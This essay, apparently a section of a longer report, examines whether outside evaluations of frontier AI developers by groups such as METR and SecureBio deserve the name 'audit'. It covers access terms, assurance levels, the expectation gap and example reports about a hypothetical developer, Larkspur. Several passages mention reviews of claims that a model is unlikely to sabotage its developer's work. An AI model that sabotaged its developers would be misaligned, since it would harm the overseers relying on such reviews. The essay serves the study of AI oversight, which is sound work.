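California may test a halfway arrangement. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Such a law would take away the developer's right to refuse an evaluator. But unless the state also gave someone the power to order a fix, Larkspur could still leave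 the monitoring gap open after hearing about it.

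## The dispute over calling external testing an audit

METR has denied being an auditor, while Brundage and colleagues have called one of its reviews an audit. Academic researchers have long used the word for tests that the company being tested never agreed to. This disagreement is partly about words, but readers who see "audit" may check less for themselves, and a company may claim credit for an audit it never had.

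### METR's case against the word

In 2024 METR tried to correct the impression that it audited AI companies. It said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude had been informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. An auditor provides meaningful oversight, so it must be able to disclose what it finds, have some influence on release decisions, and see enough to judge.
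2. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found.
3. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release.
4. Its access was too limited for a proper evaluation.
5. METR had therefore not audited the models.

METR left the first premise unstated, but the argument needs something like it.

The secrecy premise is now much weaker for METR's work at Anthropic, where METR can publish without prior approval. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can also publicly question Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted material. However, no law requires METR to disclose anything.

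Other assessors have worse terms than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the company's August risk report. METR's old objection therefore still applies to SecureBio's work with Anthropic.

These terms can also change quickly. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators. Yet on 5 October both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval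 rights over the full text of reports.

The premise about release decisions still seems true, because no published agreement appears to make a release depend on what an assessor finds. OpenAI says that outside assessments have helped shape its deployment decisions, and that reviewers' comments led it to change how it estimated the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models. But OpenAI chose to act on those comments.

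External testers' lack of power to stop a release is a poor reason not to call their work an audit, however. An accountant who signs off a company's accounts has no say over which products it launches, and neither ISO nor the IAASB requires an auditor to have such a say. The power to stop a release belongs to supervision. METR's first premise combines audit with supervision, so its standard for an audit is too high in this respect.

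METR's access has improved the most. Its six staff at Anthropic now have company computers and office space, although they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. They should have enough access to answer many questions, including whether Anthropic ran the tests it promised.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about auditing the whole company, but auditors usually work from samples, and six people could audit a narrower claim about one model or one safeguard.

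The reasons METR gave in 2024 apply much less to its current work at Anthropic than to its early work on GPT-4. But they omit the requirement that an audit's criteria be set in advance, which is one of the conditions METR's recent work most often fails to meet. A developer could therefore remove every obstacle METR listed and still not have been audited.

METR staff also worried about lending companies false credibility. They wanted to dispel the belief that METR officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if it saw something alarming. Anyone who believed this would take METR's silence as good news, even though METR might have seen nothing or been unable to talk about what it saw.

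Companies can also misuse an evaluator's refusal to call its work auditing. In a later exchange, an Anthropic employee cited METR's disclaimer to argue that a strong third-party audit was not a real option because no outside group could perform one. METR staff answered that companies' reluctance to give access and share information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. They suggested that a METR employee could work inside a company and observe its processes, much as METR staff began to do in 2026.

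### The case for a limited audit

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits can provide different degrees of assurance. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report "among the first AAL-1 audits" because it provided some assurance. In the same section, however, they write that "frontier AI auditing as we define it does not yet exist".

Taken literally, these statements conflict. Brundage and colleagues present the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as levels of frontier AI audit, so if METR performed an AAL-1 audit, at least one frontier AI audit exists.

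One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a single audit from an established practice. METR could have performed an early audit before AI had accredited auditors or agreed standards. Brundage and colleagues lend this reading some support by describing AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. But their definition describes an activity and does not mention a profession, so the reading doesn't quite fit the words "as we define it".

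A better explanation is that AAL-1 falls short of their own definition of an audit, which requires deep access to non-public information. They come close to admitting this when they concede that some other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. If so, both statements can be true, but "AAL-1 audit" is a misleading name for a step towards auditing.

Whether METR's review fits the AAL-1 description is also debatable, because that description includes running new tests. METR drew on its own measurements of Claude models' time horizons, but it had not made them for the review. The review therefore matches the part of AAL-1 about the company better than the part about testing.

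METR's conclusion was stronger than the one in Brundage and colleagues' AAL-1 example, where the auditor says only that it found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, and accountants give that kind of positive conclusion only with reasonable assurance.

The general argument is right that an audit can give limited assurance, but "limited" means only that the examiner gathered less evidence. Accountants need criteria for limited assurance too, so calling an audit "limited" cannot make up for missing criteria, such as a definition of a "very low" risk.

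### The wider use of the word in research

Another argument for calling external testing an audit is based on how researchers already use the word. Social scientists have long run "audit studies" of discrimination, in which, for example, two people who differ only in race apply for the same flat. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed similar studies of online platforms, including some in which programs pose as users. The platform does not have to agree to the study, and might behave differently if it knew it was being studied.

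Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) is probably the best-known example of such work on AI. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 people. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions that misclassified far fewer darker-skinned women.

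Staufer and colleagues use "audit" just as broadly. The argument is that if researchers have competently used the word this way for years, a test by METR or Apollo is also an audit.

The usual reply is that researchers doing this kind of work report what they observed and do not vouch for anyone. *Gender Shades* showed that three programs had a serious fault when Buolamwini and Gebru tested them. It gave customers no assurance that the programs were otherwise sound, or that a fourth company's program was any better. An auditor would have to take responsibility for a favourable conclusion as well.

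This reply does not make the research inferior. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no company's permission to test or publish, so they were more independent than most of the assessors now working inside AI companies. But the way researchers use the word "audit" shows only that external testing can be an audit in their sense, not that readers can rely on the result as they would on an accountant's opinion.

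The research sense of "audit" also fits the disputed cases poorly. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, and those tests resemble *Gender Shades* much more closely than METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports do.

Using the word this broadly can also make it less informative. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on audits of whole AI systems, found more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents reviewed did not specify who the auditor should be, and over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. The review concluded that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits". It contrasted them with certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration, under which outside auditors must complete a set course of training.

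### What readers expect from an audit

Even in accounting, where the word "audit" has a settled meaning, the public expects more than auditors promise. *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (Porter, 1993), a survey in New Zealand, attributed 34% of this gap to unreasonable expectations, such as a belief that auditors can guarantee a company's accounts. Another 50% came from duties that auditors could reasonably perform but that no law or standard required. The remaining 16% came from a perception that auditors were failing to perform their existing duties.

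By this estimate, explaining audits better to the public would address only about a third of the gap. The rest would require auditors to take on broader duties or do better work. These figures come from one country more than 30 years ago and may not apply to AI. But AI assessors probably have a harder problem, because they have no agreed list of duties. A reader can look up an accountant's duties in the professional standards, but someone who hears that an AI model was "audited" has to find out what that particular assessor did.

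False comfort can do harm because readers may drop checks they would otherwise have made. Suppose ten hospitals are considering buying access to Larkspur's model, and each plans a trial with a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. If the trials are independent and the hospitals share their results, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Larkspur then announces that its model has been "audited", after outsiders tested it for three weeks without finding the flaw. If the word "audited" leads eight hospitals to cancel their trials, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8^2, or 36%, even though the outsiders' test was itself useful.

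Defining "audit" too strictly also carries a risk. Brundage and colleagues argue that early norms about access, evaluation and disclosure act as "soft law", which shapes what formal oversight can later require. They also expect audited developers to win business from cautious customers, which would encourage other developers to get audited. If nobody may call their work an audit until the standards are perfect, customers will have no audits to ask for, and the profession may never get its first clients.

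There is little sign so far that avoiding the word "audit" has caused much delay. Illinois passed its audit requirement while METR was calling its own work "reviews" and "assessments". Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest heavily in what they call "embedded evaluation". Customers can also ask for a particular test, or access for a particular assessor, without calling it an audit.

Calling external tests audits too early could delay more thorough testing, because a developer that can call itself audited after a three-week test has less reason to pay for more. Brundage and colleagues warn that treating every audit alike could "hollow out audits where they must be strongest". Their levels are meant to prevent this, but a journalist or salesperson can easily shorten "AAL-1 audit" to "audit".

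For now, false comfort looks like a greater danger than delay. Assessors can reduce the risk of delay by saying which conditions their work did not meet and what meeting them would require. Developers would then find it harder to use the absence of audits as an excuse for not supporting any.

### The words people used in 2026

The table collects examples of how developers, assessors, governments and others described outside assessment, mostly in 2026. It is not a systematic count.

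| Who | Words used |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "Third party assessments" in November 2025; "assessors" and "embedded assessments" a year later |
| Anthropic | "Independent evaluators" and "third-party assessment" |
| METR | "Review", "independent assessment", "pilot" and "partnership" |
| Governments | "Auditor or evaluator" in the White House accord; "audit" in the Illinois law; "evaluators" in the EU code of practice |
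| Press | "Outside evaluator" (CNA); "independent monitoring group" (ETV Bharat); *auditar*, Spanish for "to audit" (Infobae) |
| Mikita Balesni, formerly of OpenAI | "External auditors" |

The companies and METR mostly avoided calling the work an audit. Infobae said in the headline of *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) that METR would audit Anthropic's models, although Anthropic called METR an evaluator. ETV Bharat described METR as a monitoring group in a report on its November assessment. This description could suggest that METR watches Anthropic continuously and would raise the alarm, which is similar to a belief METR tried to correct in 2024.

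People who know the work well also use "auditor" loosely. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Balesni, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, wrote that he had seen "external auditors" negotiating with OpenAI for slightly better access. OpenAI calls the groups it later signed up "assessors".

Anthropic's term "evaluator" fits the four requirements it lists for the role, which Infobae reports as expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Meeting these requirements would not make someone an auditor, because the list does not mention evaluation criteria, a stated level of assurance, or anyone to hold the evaluator to account.

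But avoiding the word "audit" does not always prevent false comfort. Anthropic also compared the arrangement to bank supervision. A reader could take this to mean that METR has legal powers over Anthropic, which even an auditor would not have. Krell instead objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and rotating staff.

### How to describe a test, a review and an audit

A writer can often avoid the dispute by stating what the outsiders did and what they concluded. In the examples below, outsiders test Larkspur's model, review Larkspur's argument about sabotage, and audit Larkspur's claim about refusals.

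In a test, biologists gave the May version of Larkspur's model 200 questions about laboratory work. It answered 130 correctly, while working virologists average 90. Nobody had set a score at which the model would fail. The test establishes how the model performed on those questions, but not whether it is safe to release or whether Larkspur's safeguards would stop someone from getting the same answers.

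In one review, outside reviewers read Larkspur's full argument that its model is very unlikely to sabotage the company's work, interviewed two employees and agreed with the argument. They relied on Larkspur for most of the data, and Larkspur could redact their report. The review shows that informed outsiders found the argument convincing, but their agreement may be worth very little if Larkspur gave them false data.

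An audit report might read, "Larkspur claims that its model refuses 98 of every 100 dangerous requests in a published test set. An independent auditor tested the version released on 1 June and found that it refuses 91. In the auditor's opinion, given with reasonable assurance, the claim is materially wrong." This establishes that Larkspur failed to meet a stated criterion and how confident readers can be in that finding. The finding does not cover requests outside the test set or later versions of the model.

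Each description includes the limits that matter most to a reader. For a test, these are usually the model's version and the test conditions. For a review, they are who supplied the evidence and who controlled publication. For an audit, they are the criterion and the level of assurance.

METR called its November 2026 work on Anthropic's risk report an "external review". A headline such as "Auditors clear Anthropic" would describe METR as an auditor, a role it has not claimed, and leave out its disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold.
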